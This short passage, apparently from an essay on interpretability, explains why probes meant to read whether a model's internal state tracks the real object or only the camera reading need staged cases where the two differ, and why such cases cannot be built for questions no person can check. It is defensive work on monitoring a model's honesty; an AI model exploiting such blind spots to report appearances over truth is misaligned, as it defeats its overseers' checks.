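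First, however, engineers have to find the two states. If they fit a probe only to ordinary examples, they can't tell which state it detects, because the diamond and the footage agree in all of them. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes often score well while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the intended concept. Engineers therefore need at least a few examples in which they know the object and the reading differ. They can easily stage these for a car by covering the lens while someone stands in the road, or by putting a poster of a person where nobody is standing. They can't do this for a question whose answer no person can check.
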